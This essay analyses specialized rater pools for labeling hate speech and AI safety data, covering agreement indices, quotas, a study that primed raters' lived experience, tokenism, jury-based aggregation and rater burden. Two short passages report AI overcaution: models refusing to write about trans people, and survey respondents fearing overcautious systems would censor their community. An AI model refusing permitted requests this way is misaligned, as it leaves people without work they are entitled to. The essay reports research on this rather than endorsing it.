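The measure divides agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders, so a result above 1 means members agree more with each other. The researchers applied it to 104 Americans who all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Black raters scored 0.193/0.181, or about 1.06, which is not significantly different from 1. Asian women scored 0.073/0.134, or 0.54, so they agreed with outsiders almost twice as much as with each other. White men scored 1.26 and white women 0.75, a difference that a single "white" category would hide.

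There were only nine Asian women and nine white men, so a few unusual people could have produced these scores. When the researchers corrected for the large number of comparisons, the result for white men remained significant and the one for Asian women did not.

Results are similar for larger groups. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues had 637 people rate how harmful AI-generated images were. The index was 1.04 for all raters aged 18 to 27 and 1.12 for all Black raters, but 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. A high index doesn't mean high agreement. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that the 1.12 for all Black raters comes from alphas of 0.257 among themselves and 0.230 with others.

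### Larger pools, quotas and published disagreement

The simplest remedy is to hire more raters. Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for about 50 ratings, or 45 cents each. At that price, having five people rate each of Google's 25,500 comments would cost about $57,000 per pool. Having 41 people rate each comment, enough to identify the majority view in a 60–40 split nine times out of ten, would cost about $470,000 per pool.

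A project could save money by starting with five raters and adding more only when they disagree. Five people would disagree on 91% of the posts that divide their group 60–40, so this approach would catch most of the difficult cases. But adding raters reduces only the effect of chance. If older people rarely join a platform, hiring a thousand of its members instead of five won't bring in their views.

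Quotas within the group address that problem directly. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, which cost at least $15,500 for 1,000 images. Each additional trait multiplies the number of combinations. Splitting the 30 by LGBTQ identity would make 60, and splitting those by three political leanings would make 180, which would require more than 4,000 people. Equal quotas also give small subgroups as many raters as large ones, so researchers must weight the ratings before the average can represent the whole group.

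Some quotas are impossible to fill. For *Measuring Relationship Influences on Romantic Couples' Cancer-Related Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, researchers ran four copies of their study on Prolific to balance race and sexual orientation, but had to open recruitment to all cancer survivors because too few from diverse backgrounds were eligible. Rastogi and colleagues included only men and women because Prolific couldn't supply enough people of other genders. Yet when Prabhakaran and colleagues analyzed a global set of offensiveness ratings, the 41 raters who were neither men nor women agreed with each other more than twice as much as with everyone else. The group is small, but the finding suggests that quotas may leave out people with a distinct view.

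Whoever recruits the pool also has to decide which traits need quotas. The chatbot ratings varied with combinations of race and gender but not with age, while the offensiveness ratings varied with age and region. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest having a broad pool rate a small batch first, then recruiting according to the differences it reveals. This adds a stage but costs less than filling unnecessary quotas.

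Publishing every rating is the cheapest remedy, since the project has already paid for them. Users can then see, for example, that a label of "harmful" came from a vote of three to two. But with so few raters, the split is an unreliable measure of opinion in the group. Five people drawn at random from a group divided 60–40 will split three to two in the same direction only 35% of the time.

The ratings are also more useful if they come with information about the raters, but sharing that information may conflict with promises of privacy. Chance and colleagues promised their raters to release demographic data only in aggregate unless a rater agreed otherwise. That protects people in a pool of six, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether age, nationality or being trans explains who disagreed.

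## Screening for lived experience compared with prompting raters to recall it

Recruiting raters by identity helps only if they draw on their experience when they read a post, and raters hurrying through a list of comments may not. In *Activating the Annotator* (October 2026), Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed had some raters take part in a short guided conversation about their own lives before labeling, to bring that experience to mind. They compared the effect of the conversation with that of recruiting people for relevant experience.

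### From conversation to label

The 104 raters came from Prolific and lived in the United States or Canada. Half were screened raters, whose profiles suggested direct experience of the topic they would judge, such as having immigrated. The other half were comparison raters, whose profiles suggested they lacked that experience. In each half, 30 people had the conversation and 22 did not.

Each person labeled ten short synthetic posts about immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality. The posts were deliberately ambiguous (for example, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable").

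Raters in the conversation group first described their connection to the topic and read a short vignette. The immigration vignette was about a town meeting on housing for undocumented migrants, where one crowd demanded strict border enforcement and another handed out tea.

A chatbot then asked about the rater's life, one question at a time, for up to five turns. It began with the most specific or emotional thing the rater had said, then moved on to other parts of their background. Its instructions listed seven of these: culture and place, language, class and work, race, gender and sexuality, disability, and closeness to the people affected. If a reply had 12 words or fewer, the chatbot asked for a particular memory instead of changing the subject. The researchers credit the list of seven to *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025), which describes only four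 dimensions: sense of self, health, social and cultural life, and learning.

Next, a language model turned the conversation into a first-person summary of at least 120 words. Raters reviewed the summary and could reopen it while they worked. They rated each post's harm from 1 ("not harmful") to 5 ("clearly harmful"), said whom the post targeted, and gave their reasons in at least 50 words. They also rated from 1 to 5 how relevant their identity or experience felt. Raters who didn't have the conversation did the same labeling but described their connection to the topic only afterward.

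### Effects of screening and of the conversation

| Raters | Number | Relevance to themselves | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened, with conversation | 30 | 3.51 | 3.16 |
| Screened, without conversation | 22 | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| Comparison, with conversation | 30 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Comparison, without conversation | 22 | 2.68 | 2.68 |

Screened raters found the posts more relevant to themselves than comparison raters did (3.38 vs. 2.97, p = .026), but did not rate them significantly more harmful (p = .61). The conversation raised relevance by the same amount, from 2.94 to 3.35 (p = .041), and also raised harm ratings, from 2.78 to 3.12 (p = .029). A cautious significance threshold for two main measures would be .025, and neither effect of the conversation meets it.

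The screened raters' harm ratings were about 0.13 higher than those of the comparison raters. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.3, by a rough estimate from the published p-values. Screening could therefore have no effect or one as large as the conversation's, so these results don't show whether the conversation matters more than recruitment.

The conversation had larger effects on comparison raters. It raised their harm ratings by 0.40, compared with 0.28 for screened raters, and their relevance ratings by 0.51, compared with 0.31. Munir and colleagues don't test whether the effects differ between the two groups. Each group includes only half the raters, so the margin of error on the difference is about twice that on the overall effect. For harm, the difference is 0.12, with a margin of error of about 0.6.

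The mix of topics also inflated the effect on relevance. Immigration posts, which seemed the most relevant even without the conversation, made up 60% of the ratings in the conversation group and 45% in the other group. With the same mix in both groups, relevance would have risen by about 0.33 instead of 0.41. The rise in harm ratings would have stayed about the same.

Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.111 to 0.066. Both values are close to chance, as expected for posts chosen to divide readers. The drop came from the religion posts (0.103 to 0.001) and the gender posts (0.130 to 0.031), each of which had only 12 raters with the conversation and 12 without. On immigration posts, which had more than half the raters, alpha rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096.

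The researchers also measured the entropy of raters' answers, which is 0 if everyone picks the same answer and 2.32 bits if raters spread evenly over all five. Average entropy rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits, with increases on 20 of the 30 posts. The researchers welcome the wider spread because they want to record the range of ways people read a post, whereas rater training usually aims for agreement.

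### What the raters wrote

Two coders read 240 of the written reasons, from six people in each of the four groups, to find out what raters were drawing on. Raters appealed to their own position in 51% of reasons after the conversation, compared with 21% without it, through a personal episode, membership in a group, or familiarity with a type of rhetoric. The share of reasons that relied only on a post's literal wording fell from 41% to 13%. Raters were no more hesitant after the conversation, and most still committed to a single reading.

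The share of reasons that mentioned any of the seven parts of a person's background rose from 10% to 48% among comparison raters and from 37% to 57% among screened raters. Raters often mentioned a different part of their background from the one the screening had asked about. For example, some straight men who judged posts about gender cited their class or the region where they grew up.

Munir and colleagues conclude that experience behaves like a state that a task can activate rather than a fixed trait. In their view, everyone has a background in all seven areas but does not always use it. This would explain why comparison raters responded so strongly to the conversation. It also fits the finding that 10 of the 12 raters who had the conversation used themes from their summary for some posts but not others.

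The raters' written reasons are good evidence that the conversation changed how they justified their labels, but weaker evidence of how they chose those labels. The form invited every rater to say whether their identity or experience had affected their reading, and those who had just discussed their lives had more to say. Raters may also misjudge what influenced them. One immigrant's reasons consistently relied on recognizing a type of rhetoric, but the rater later attributed these readings to education rather than immigration.

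Raters appealed to their own position in 73% of the reasons that applied a theme from their summary, compared with 30% of the reasons with no detectable link to the summary. This comparison is partly circular, because a reason that draws on the rater's life story will almost always count as personal.

Repetition could also have inflated the comparison group's result. Two of the 12 raters who had the conversation ended all ten of their reasons with the same sentence, whatever the post said. The researchers don't say which group these two belonged to. If both were comparison raters and all 20 of their reasons counted as mentioning background, excluding them would lower the group's share of such reasons from 48% to 23%.

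Raters could also have had a chatbot write their reasons, though this was probably rare. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to about 713,000 submissions and found that workers had used ChatGPT's help in 1% of them. They had no records from other chatbots, and workers used ChatGPT's help more often in longer tasks. Munir and colleagues disabled pasting and asked raters to use their own words.

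### Can experience be both a trait and a state?

Psychologists have evidence that drawing attention to an identity changes later judgments. In *Determinants of automatic age and race bias*, researchers directed participants' attention either to being white or to being young. In a later, unrelated task, those who had thought about race showed more automatic racial bias, and those who had thought about age showed more automatic age bias.

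*A Longitudinal Mediation Analysis of the Interrelations among Exclusionary Immigration Policy*, a study of Latino adolescents, describes the centrality of ethnicity to a person's sense of self as a relatively stable trait once established.

These views are compatible because a rater's past experiences don't change between tasks, but whether the rater thinks of them can. A conversation can only remind raters of experiences they have had. A straight man who thinks about his working-class childhood may read a post about gender differently, but he still doesn't know what it is like to read it as a woman or a gay man. The comparison raters' results show that the conversation gave them personal grounds for their labels, but not that it gave them the targeted group's view.

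### Could raters have guessed the aim?

Participants sometimes work out what researchers are looking for and try to supply it, which is called a demand effect. The people who had the conversation knew the study was about lived experience, and may have rated posts as more relevant or more harmful because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

Munir and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to please the researchers may have affected the relevance ratings. They treat the lower agreement on harm as evidence against such an effect there, because raters pushed toward one answer should agree more. That doesn't follow if only some raters respond to the pressure. If ten raters would all label a post ambiguous, but five choose the same harsher label to please the researchers, the entropy of the labels rises from 0 to 1 bit. Raters might also have thought the researchers wanted personal answers,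 which would vary from person to person.

Evidence from other experiments is more reassuring. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review work in economics in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026) and conclude that the potential impact of demand effects appears limited. *Demand effects in survey experiments*, which tested for them among more than 12,000 participants, argues that online surveys are fairly resistant. But a conversation about one's own life followed by a personal summary gives participants a much stronger hint of what researchers expect than most surveys do.

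The vignettes are another possible cause. The religion vignette described a bakery that faced a boycott and hostile reviews after it celebrated a minority holiday, and harm ratings rose most for the religion posts, from 2.53 to 3.33. The gender vignette described an argument in which both sides complained of unfair treatment, and ratings for the gender posts barely changed, from 2.94 to 2.88. Reading about hostility toward a religious minority could make a post about religion seem more threatening even if the reader recalls nothing from their own life. With so few raters per topic, the pattern may be chance. A group that read the vignette but skipped the conversation would have helped separate the effect of the vignette from that of the conversation.

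### What the screening questions measured

The screening used broad categories. For the gender topic, anyone who was a woman, gay, bisexual, asexual or nonbinary counted as having relevant experience. A straight woman therefore qualified to judge the post "There are two genders", which bears most directly on transgender and nonbinary people. For religion, the screened raters were six Muslims, three Hindus and three Buddhists, though several posts alluded specifically to Muslims, such as by mentioning a halal butcher or prayer five times a day.

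Screening was imperfect for the comparison group too. When Munir and colleagues asked raters to describe their connection to the topic, five of the 12 comparison raters for religion and two of the 12 for gender reported direct personal experience. Weak screening would make the two groups more alike and could hide a real effect of experience on harm ratings.

For 97 of the 104 raters, answers matched the screening, which shows only that those raters were consistent. Prolific's demographic data are self-reported, as *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (2026) notes, and someone who had lied to qualify would have a reason to repeat the lie.

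How often people lie about their eligibility depends on what they gain and how easily they can guess the criteria. Langkammer, writing for the Penn Memory Center, describes an experiment that offered payment for a survey about flu vaccination. Between 10.5% and 22.8% of participants falsely claimed to meet the eligibility requirement. Wessling, Huber and Netzer found that as many as 80% of those who completed a paid study on Mechanical Turk had misrepresented themselves to get in. They also found that impostors can answer other questions differently from people who qualify.

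The risk of admitting impostors is greatest for small groups, as Chandler and Paolacci (2017) also warn in *Lie for a Dime*. Suppose 2% of the people outside a group falsely claim to belong to it. If the group makes up half of a platform's members, 2% of those who claim membership are impostors, but if it makes up 1%, 66% are. Specialized pools often recruit from small groups, so false claims matter more for them than for a study of women or immigrants.

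Recruiters can make lying harder by not revealing which answer qualifies. *Beyond the Prank* (2026), a study of people who deliberately waste scammers' time, hid its criteria from applicants. It also interviewed two applicants who had failed the screening, and both gave vague and inconsistent answers.

A recruiter could also ask people directly about their experience. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, having been a target of toxic content multiplied the odds of a "toxic" label by 1.48. The survey asked about this after the labeling, so the question couldn't have prompted raters to recall the experience while they labeled. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to AI systems were. Experience of online toxicity was among the strongest predictors of higher ratings, while race and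 sexual orientation dropped out of the model. However, all the raters' traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, so even a better screening question would do little to predict how a particular person will label.

### Synthetic posts and machine-written summaries

The researchers chose posts they thought people with direct experience would read differently. Yet the screened raters' harm ratings hardly differed from the comparison raters'. Either the screening missed the relevant experience, the posts didn't divide readers as intended, or there were too few raters to detect a difference. Real posts labeled by people whose experience the researchers had confirmed would help show which explanation is right.

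The summaries raise a different problem, because raters may have relied on a language model's account of their lives. Munir and colleagues checked 12 summaries against the conversations and found that five contained something the conversation didn't support, such as an added emotion or a stronger claim. The instructions made such errors likely because they prohibited additions but also required at least 120 words, three dimensions of experience and a warm tone. Half of the 12 conversations consisted mostly of short, general answers, which left little to summarize faithfully.

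The researchers adapted the method from *Micro-narratives* (Skeggs, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which tested it with 254 people aged 18 to 20. Users said it captured the facts of a situation more accurately than an ordinary open-ended question. But people can like a summary that subtly changes their meaning, and the change can be serious. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) describes a Black interviewee who recalled having few positive interactions with white people while growing up, which a language model summarized as "hatred for white people".

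The chatbot and the summaries used two small, fairly old models. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it might still change how people sound. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tested three much stronger models by having them revise 300 personal stories. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice made the changes smaller but mostly left their direction the same. Munir and colleagues could avoid the problem by showing raters their own answers instead of a summary.

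### Identity noted beside each label

Raters can also reflect on their experience without a chatbot. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 Prolific workers to describe their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. The workers then rated the fairness of two texts, a job ad for a secretary and an ad for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted passages, tagged each with one or more parts of their identity that had shaped their judgment, and explained the connection. Five workers also gave interviews.

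The results support the idea that different experiences come to mind for different texts. One Black woman cited her gender when she criticized the job ad and her ethnicity when she criticized the beauty ad. The researchers had written the texts to raise questions of fairness, though, so the ads may have suggested which identity to mention.

Identity labels were also a poor guide to people's reasons. One woman objected that poorer people couldn't afford the product but tagged the passage only with "gender". Two others reacted in opposite ways to an offer of "flawless fairness". It made one feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while the other took it to mean she wasn't pretty enough. A demographic form would record both as women, and only their explanations show why they disagreed.

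Reflection sometimes changed a worker's judgment. One worker rated the job ad "very fair", then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude people fluent in English as a second language. If the worker had labeled the ad and moved on, the first rating would have stayed in the dataset.

Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group, so they can't say how often reflection changes a label. They also studied fairness in advertising rather than hate speech. Some workers wrote almost nothing, which the researchers interpret as a choice not to engage. The researchers also acknowledge that some answers were performative, meaning people may have said what the exercise seemed to call for. Munir and colleagues' study has the same weakness, and both studies found that recalling such experiences can be upsetting.

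### Recruiting, prompting or both

Neither study gives a team good reason to stop recruiting by identity. Prompting can't supply knowledge that outsiders lack, such as the meaning of "41%" in transphobic posts. If a task requires such knowledge, the team still needs someone who has it and should ask candidates about it directly.

Prompting is more promising when a team wants to find posts that people read differently. It works with whatever raters are available and may bring out differences that no screening question covered. But neither study had correct answers to check the labels against, so a harsher label isn't necessarily a better one. One post in Munir and colleagues' study reads, "I believe women. I also believe due process." A classifier that learns to flag such remarks could catch some veiled hostility but also remove many sincere comments.

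The conversation and related steps added about 11 minutes to a typical session. Munir and colleagues suggest reusing each rater's summary to spread that time over hundreds of posts. This may not work if experience is a temporary state, since the effect could fade. Even over ten posts, 44% of the reasons written after the conversation had no detectable link to the summary.

A team that compares a specialized pool with ordinary raters should give both groups the same instructions. If it tells only the specialized pool that their experience matters, it could mistake an effect of the instructions for an effect of identity.

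The best test would randomly assign people from inside and outside the group to a relevant conversation, an unrelated conversation or no conversation, then have them all label the same real posts. It would have to be much larger than Munir and colleagues' study. If raters varied as much as theirs did, a version with two conditions would need about 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.34 between the conversation's effects on insiders and outsiders.

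## Tokenism and how much power the raters have

A company can recruit suitable raters, help them draw on their experience, and then ignore their labels. Critics call this tokenism, which means including a few members of a group for show without giving them influence over the outcome.

### Kanter's tokens

In sociology, the term has a narrower meaning. Kanter (1977), in *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life*, used "token" for a member of a minority that makes up roughly 15% or less of a group. She studied a corporate sales force of about 300 people, 20 of them women. Colleagues watched the saleswomen closely, exaggerated the differences between the sexes, and treated each woman as a representative of women in general. Kanter attributed this to the women's small numbers, not to anything about women. Izraeli, in *Sex Effects or Structural Effects?*, later tested the theory on union workers'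 committees and found that such pressures, and differences in power, were significantly stronger in committees with a lopsided sex ratio than in balanced ones.

A lone gay man among ten crowd raters is a token by Kanter's numerical definition, but because the other raters never meet him, they can only outvote him, not watch or stereotype him. A specialized pool has no such minority, but it can still be token in the everyday sense, because a company can ignore a whole pool's ratings as easily as one person's. Part of Kanter's account also applies to the pool, because recruiters choose its raters to represent a group, just as colleagues saw the saleswomen Kanter studied as representatives of women.

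### Questions to ask of a pool

A rater pool can be token even if it includes many people from the targeted group, because whoever controls the rest of the process can limit their influence. For example, accurate labels achieve little if the posts that most worry the group never reach its raters. To judge whether a pool is token, it is more useful to ask who defined harm, who picked the texts, whether the labels could change a decision, whether the raters learned what happened to their work, and whether they could object.

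| Pool | Who defined harm | Who chose the texts | Use of the labels | Raters' chance to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's two pools | Google | Researchers | Test classifiers and a public dataset | None reported |
| Brexit tweets | Researchers | Researchers | Test classifiers | One rater explained a label |
| Transphobia team | Researchers and raters | Researchers | Test classifiers and a public dataset | Consensus meetings |
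| *ALTO* | Researchers and raters | Partner groups, researchers and a model | Test classifiers | Meetings about the guidelines |
| ModelCitizens | Each rater, on the researchers' scale | Researchers; in-group raters checked the threads | Two public classifiers | None reported |
| Reclaimed slurs | Each rater | Researchers | Comparison with Perspective | Some discussions with researchers |

The last column combines feedback and objections because researchers report little about either. In the small teams that met, raters had the most influence over what counted as harm. In ModelCitizens, the in-group raters' answers became the gold label, but Suvarna and colleagues set the cutoff for harm. A post that every in-group rater scored 3 out of 5 was labeled harmless.

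There is no public evidence that labels from any of these pools changed what a website removed. This is a stronger criticism of Google, which ran Perspective and could have told its raters how it would use their work, than of a university team, which has no website to moderate.

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of "participation-washing", where an organization involves people mainly to make its plans look legitimate. It distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Most labeling is work, as when crowd workers labeled the millions of images in ImageNet, which is used to train recognition systems. Consultation means asking for people's views during a short project, and it can end up being only for show if the experts don't act on those views. Justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides.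 The partner organizations in *ALTO* came closest to this, since they helped find the abuse as well as label it.

A rater pool can be useful without having power. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American corporations involved users in designing office technology in the 1970s and 1980s, which improved some products but was very unlikely to empower the participants. A specialized pool could similarly give its community a better classifier but no say in how a company uses it.

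### Participants who helped define harm

In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* (2025), Ungless, Dev and colleagues involved trans and nonbinary people before there was anything to label. The researchers, mostly at Google, wanted a list of the ways AI language models can harm this community.

The researchers began with their own list of harms, based on earlier research, experiments with Gemini and ChatGPT, a trans forum on Reddit, and a public collection of chatbot conversations. A survey of about 110 trans and nonbinary Americans then added 13 harms. Finally, 20 people with both lived experience and a background in areas such as advocacy or research met in five online workshops. These participants added more harmful behaviors, grouped the consequences into categories, and voted on which behaviors developers should address first. The researchers arranged the workshops so that none would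 have only one person of color, a sensible precaution against the pressures Kanter described.

Some of the harms on the final list would not show up in toxicity labels. One is a model's refusal to write about trans people, which treats them as a taboo subject. Another is that a model almost never gives trans characters fat bodies. This second harm exists only as a pattern across many stories, so a rater who judges one text at a time can't report it, and adding more raters to an ordinary labeling project wouldn't help.

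The researchers still kept much of the control, including the final say. They limited the project to the content of a model's answers, although participants also worried about privacy, lost jobs and the environment. They merged the five workshops' lists into one, under headings from an earlier classification of harms. Ungless and colleagues recognized that their own beliefs could displace the participants' at this stage, and kept returning to the transcripts to prevent it. Most of them belong to the community, which may have helped.

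In the second part of the survey, the 104 respondents split evenly on whether a model should never produce a reclaimed slur. When a user was clearly using such a slur in a reclaimed way, 69 thought the model should answer and repeat the word where relevant, but only 27 thought so when the user's meaning was unclear. Developers are free to ignore the list, and those who want to follow the community must still decide which members to follow and how to judge a user's intentions.

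### Ways to count a pool's labels

A pool's power over a particular post depends on how its labels are counted. Suppose someone writes *Congratulations to another "woman" of the year* under an article about a trans actress. The insult is in the quotation marks, which some readers will miss. Four of five trans raters call the comment toxic, and so do three of 15 other raters. The website removes comments that score above 50%.

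| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 7/20 = 35% | Stays |
| Four votes for each trans rater | (4 × 4 + 3) / (5 × 4 + 15) = 54% | Removed |
| Separate scores | 80% of trans raters, 20% of others | The website decides |
| Trans raters can force a removal | 80% of them call it toxic | Removed |
| Seven of 12 jury seats for trans raters | (7 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) / 12 = 55% | Removed |

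Extra weight changes the result only if each trans rater's vote counts more than three times as much as anyone else's. With double weight, the score would be 11/25, or 44%, and the comment would stay. A website's promise of extra weight therefore means very little unless it publishes the number.

The website can ignore separate scores, but if it publishes them, anyone can see that it kept a comment that 80% of trans raters objected to. The website would then have to defend its choice instead of pointing to an average.

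A veto can either force a removal or block one. In the table, trans raters can use it to force a removal. A veto that blocks removals would not affect this comment, but it would protect a friendly use of a reclaimed slur that most outsiders called toxic. Under the inclusive classifier for the Brexit tweets, either group could get a tweet flagged, but neither could block a flag.

### Seats on a jury

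The last row of the table is based on *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system that lets a website's operator decide how many seats each group gets. The system used ratings from the 17,280 people who took part in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Its model learned to predict how each person would rate a new comment, based on the comment's text and the person's traits and past ratings.

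The operator describes a jury, such as six women and six men. The program draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every member's vote, and returns the verdict of the median jury. If 80% of trans raters and 20% of others would call the comment about the actress toxic, a 12-person jury with *s* trans members would give it an average score of 0.2 + 0.05*s*. The average exceeds one half only if at least seven members are trans. Even with seven, only about 54% of the juries drawn would have a majority for removal, and the rest would tie or vote to keep the comment. The program shows operators this spread as well as the verdict.

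A site can also assign seats by topic. In one of Gordon and colleagues' scenarios, a news-sharing site reserves four of the 12 seats for the group an article concerns, such as women for an article about women's rights. With four seats for trans raters, the comment about the actress would score only 40%, so the website would keep it.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries and analyzed the choices of 16 of them. The moderators gave nonwhite people 2.9 times their share of the original ratings, and nonbinary people 31.5 times theirs. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions. The reversals were concentrated on divisive comments. Two raters disagreed 46.4% of the time on comments where the decision was reversed, compared with 37.2% on the others.

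The 13.6% may overstate the effect of reassigning the seats, because the ordinary classifier was also a different, less accurate model. The researchers could have isolated that effect by running the jury model with both the original mix of raters and the moderators' juries, then counting the decisions that differed.

Jury learning gives the operator more control than it gives the raters. The people on these juries don't vote on the comment or discuss it with each other, and the program can use them as jurors without their knowledge. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unlikely to change existing power structures much and could help platforms avoid blame. An operator could also produce a racist classifier by choosing racist jurors.

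They recommend that organizations publish the composition of their juries and let the people affected challenge it, as lawyers in American courts can challenge the removal of jurors. This would give those people a clearer way to object than any pool in the earlier table did. To give the raters themselves more power, an organization would also have to let them correct the model's predictions of their votes.

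### The case for deference

Several of these rules require outsiders to accept the targeted group's judgment over their own. One argument for this deference is that the group knows more. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) discusses research that treats disagreement among raters as information instead of noise. It counts lived experience as expertise and separates two meanings of "bias" that researchers often confuse. A rater whose answers are far from the average is statistically biased but need not be prejudiced. If that rater is the only one who understands a post, the average may reflect the other raters' prejudice.

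*Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* makes a similar case. It examines how two language models answered real questions about trans identity, and finds that hostility in the answers was often too subtle to recognize without a deep understanding of trans people's position. The analysis relies on the researchers' own knowledge of the community, so it is good evidence of what insiders can notice but doesn't measure how much outsiders would have missed.

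The other main argument is that the group has more to lose from a wrong decision, as Gupta and colleagues point out. Fleisig and colleagues object to simple averaging partly because it ignores these unequal consequences. This argument applies even when everyone understands a post, as with the Brexit tweet that called a refugee a "savage".

The two arguments for deferring to the targeted group lead to different rules. If the reason is the group's knowledge, its raters' judgments should count for more on coded insults but not on open ones. If the reason is that the group bears the harm, their judgments should count for more on both.

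### Objections and replies

A targeted group's knowledge of an insult doesn't automatically entitle it to decide what happens to the writer, because moderation also affects the writer and everyone who might have read the post. Members of the group often write posts themselves, and some respondents to Ungless and colleagues' survey feared that overcautious AI systems would censor their community.

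Fleisig and colleagues partly answer this by placing labeling tasks on a range from "expert-driven" to "democratic". Medical labels require people with medical training, while labels about a community's norms should reflect all its members. Moderation involves both kinds of judgment. A specialized pool could have the main say on what a post means and how much it hurts, and a wider group could decide which harms justify removing a post. Fleisig and colleagues also cite Edenberg and Wood's philosophical argument that people in free societies always disagree about norms but can still find fair terms of cooperation. On this view, people who dislike a decision may still have reason to accept the rule behind it if the rule is fair to them too.

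Separating the two judgments also has a practical advantage. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were less willing to say that a rule, such as a dress code, had been broken than to say that the features it prohibited were present. Raters who believe they are only describing a comment may label it more harshly than they would if they knew the writer could lose an account, so a company should tell them how its system will use the labels.

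Members of a group can also be partial. In Google's study, some of the African American raters' leniency may have reflected sympathy for jokes about Republicans, and training on their labels increased false alarms about the word "gay". Outsiders have political loyalties and prejudices too, so replacing the pool with an ordinary crowd wouldn't make the labels neutral, but that doesn't mean the targeted group should make the final decision. Fleisig and colleagues offer a better safeguard, which is to state openly whose views count and by how much, since people can contest an explicit rule more easily than a majority vote that looks neutral.

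The hardest objection to answer is that recruiting by identity treats people as interchangeable. A jury seat marked "Black" can go to any Black person in the dataset, much as Kanter's saleswomen had to stand for all women. Gordon and colleagues' own results show how much group membership leaves out. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average error in predicting a person's rating was 0.90 from the text alone, 0.81 with the person's groups added, and 0.61 when the model also learned about the individual. The program therefore models people separately and shows where each juror stands within the group, but operators can still assign seats by category.

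Fleisig and colleagues reply that people from different backgrounds should be heard even if they often agree. This is a good reason to include them, but not to treat a few of them as speaking for their whole group.

Sloane and colleagues also argue that deference to participants is hard to maintain as a product spreads. Participants help to design it for one setting, and the company then sells it in others without paying for more participation. A classifier that reflects the judgments of trans Americans could end up moderating posts in countries where trans people use different words, face different threats, and had no say in its design.

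These replies support deference on what a post means more than on what should happen to its author. They also make a power to veto removals easier to defend than a power to force them. If most members of a group consider a joke about themselves harmless, outsiders have little reason to remove it on the group's behalf. Forcing a removal imposes the group's judgment on someone else, so it needs a stronger justification. A veto can still leave up posts that hurt a minority within the group.

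### Meta's change of rules in 2025

Even a pool with a veto has limited power if the company can rewrite the rules. In January 2025, Meta replaced its hate speech policy with one on "hateful conduct". The new version allowed users to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, on the grounds that such claims were part of political and religious debate. If a classifier had learned from the transphobia team's labels to flag every post that calls trans people mentally ill, Meta's new rules would still have allowed those posts.

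Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy still lists sexual orientation and gender identity as protected characteristics, but the company narrowed what counts as an attack on LGBTQ people. What counts as an attack is much the same question that projects ask specialized raters to answer.

The earlier policy also left important decisions to Meta. It allowed people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, but required them to make their intent clear, and Meta reserved the right to remove posts when it wasn't. A rater pool could have helped judge whether the intent was clear, but it would still have been applying Meta's rule.

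Some of the people the old rules protected also had reason to want looser enforcement. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and cited reports that some of these mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ content. It hoped Meta would relax restrictions uniformly, not just on heated topics in American politics.

There is no public evidence that Meta consulted any of the pools described here, let alone overruled one. A company that wanted to give its raters lasting influence would have to make commitments before a dispute arose. It could agree to consult the pool before changing a rule that affects the group, and to publish its reasons whenever it rejects the pool's advice.

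## The burden on raters: exposure, disclosure and pay

Raters in a specialized pool have to read the abuse whether or not the company follows their advice. Many already face the same insults in their own lives.

### How a small pool concentrates exposure

A third of Google's sample, 8,500 comments, mentioned LGBTQ people. Five ratings of each comment make 42,500 labels, which is about 43 each if 1,000 crowd workers share the work and 850 each if 50 LGBTQ raters do. If 30% of the comments are toxic, each LGBTQ rater reads about 255 toxic comments about people like themselves, while each crowd worker reads about 13.

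Recruiting more raters from a group reduces each person's share of the labeling but not the group's total. In a crowd that mirrors the US population, LGBTQ people (4.5%) would supply about 1,900 of the 42,500 labels. In a specialized pool they supply all 42,500, or 22 times as many. For African Americans, the increase is more than sevenfold.

The small community teams had workloads similar to those of the 50 imaginary raters. In the transphobia project, the four hired raters labeled about 870 posts each on average, and nearly half of all the posts were transphobic. The first author read all 3,479. The women who worked on *ALTO* labeled roughly 1,000 items each. ModelCitizens spread its work across many more people, with about 49 ratings per person.

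*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026), a review of two decades of work on Arabic language technology, recommends spreading difficult labeling across teams instead of leaving it to a few individuals. Recruiting raters by identity makes this harder, especially when the group is small.

These loads are light compared with those of professional content moderators, who may review hundreds or thousands of items a day. The workers who rated the Kennedy corpus took about two minutes to answer ten questions about each comment. At that pace, 850 comments would take about 27 hours, less than a normal working week.

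### Evidence of psychological harm

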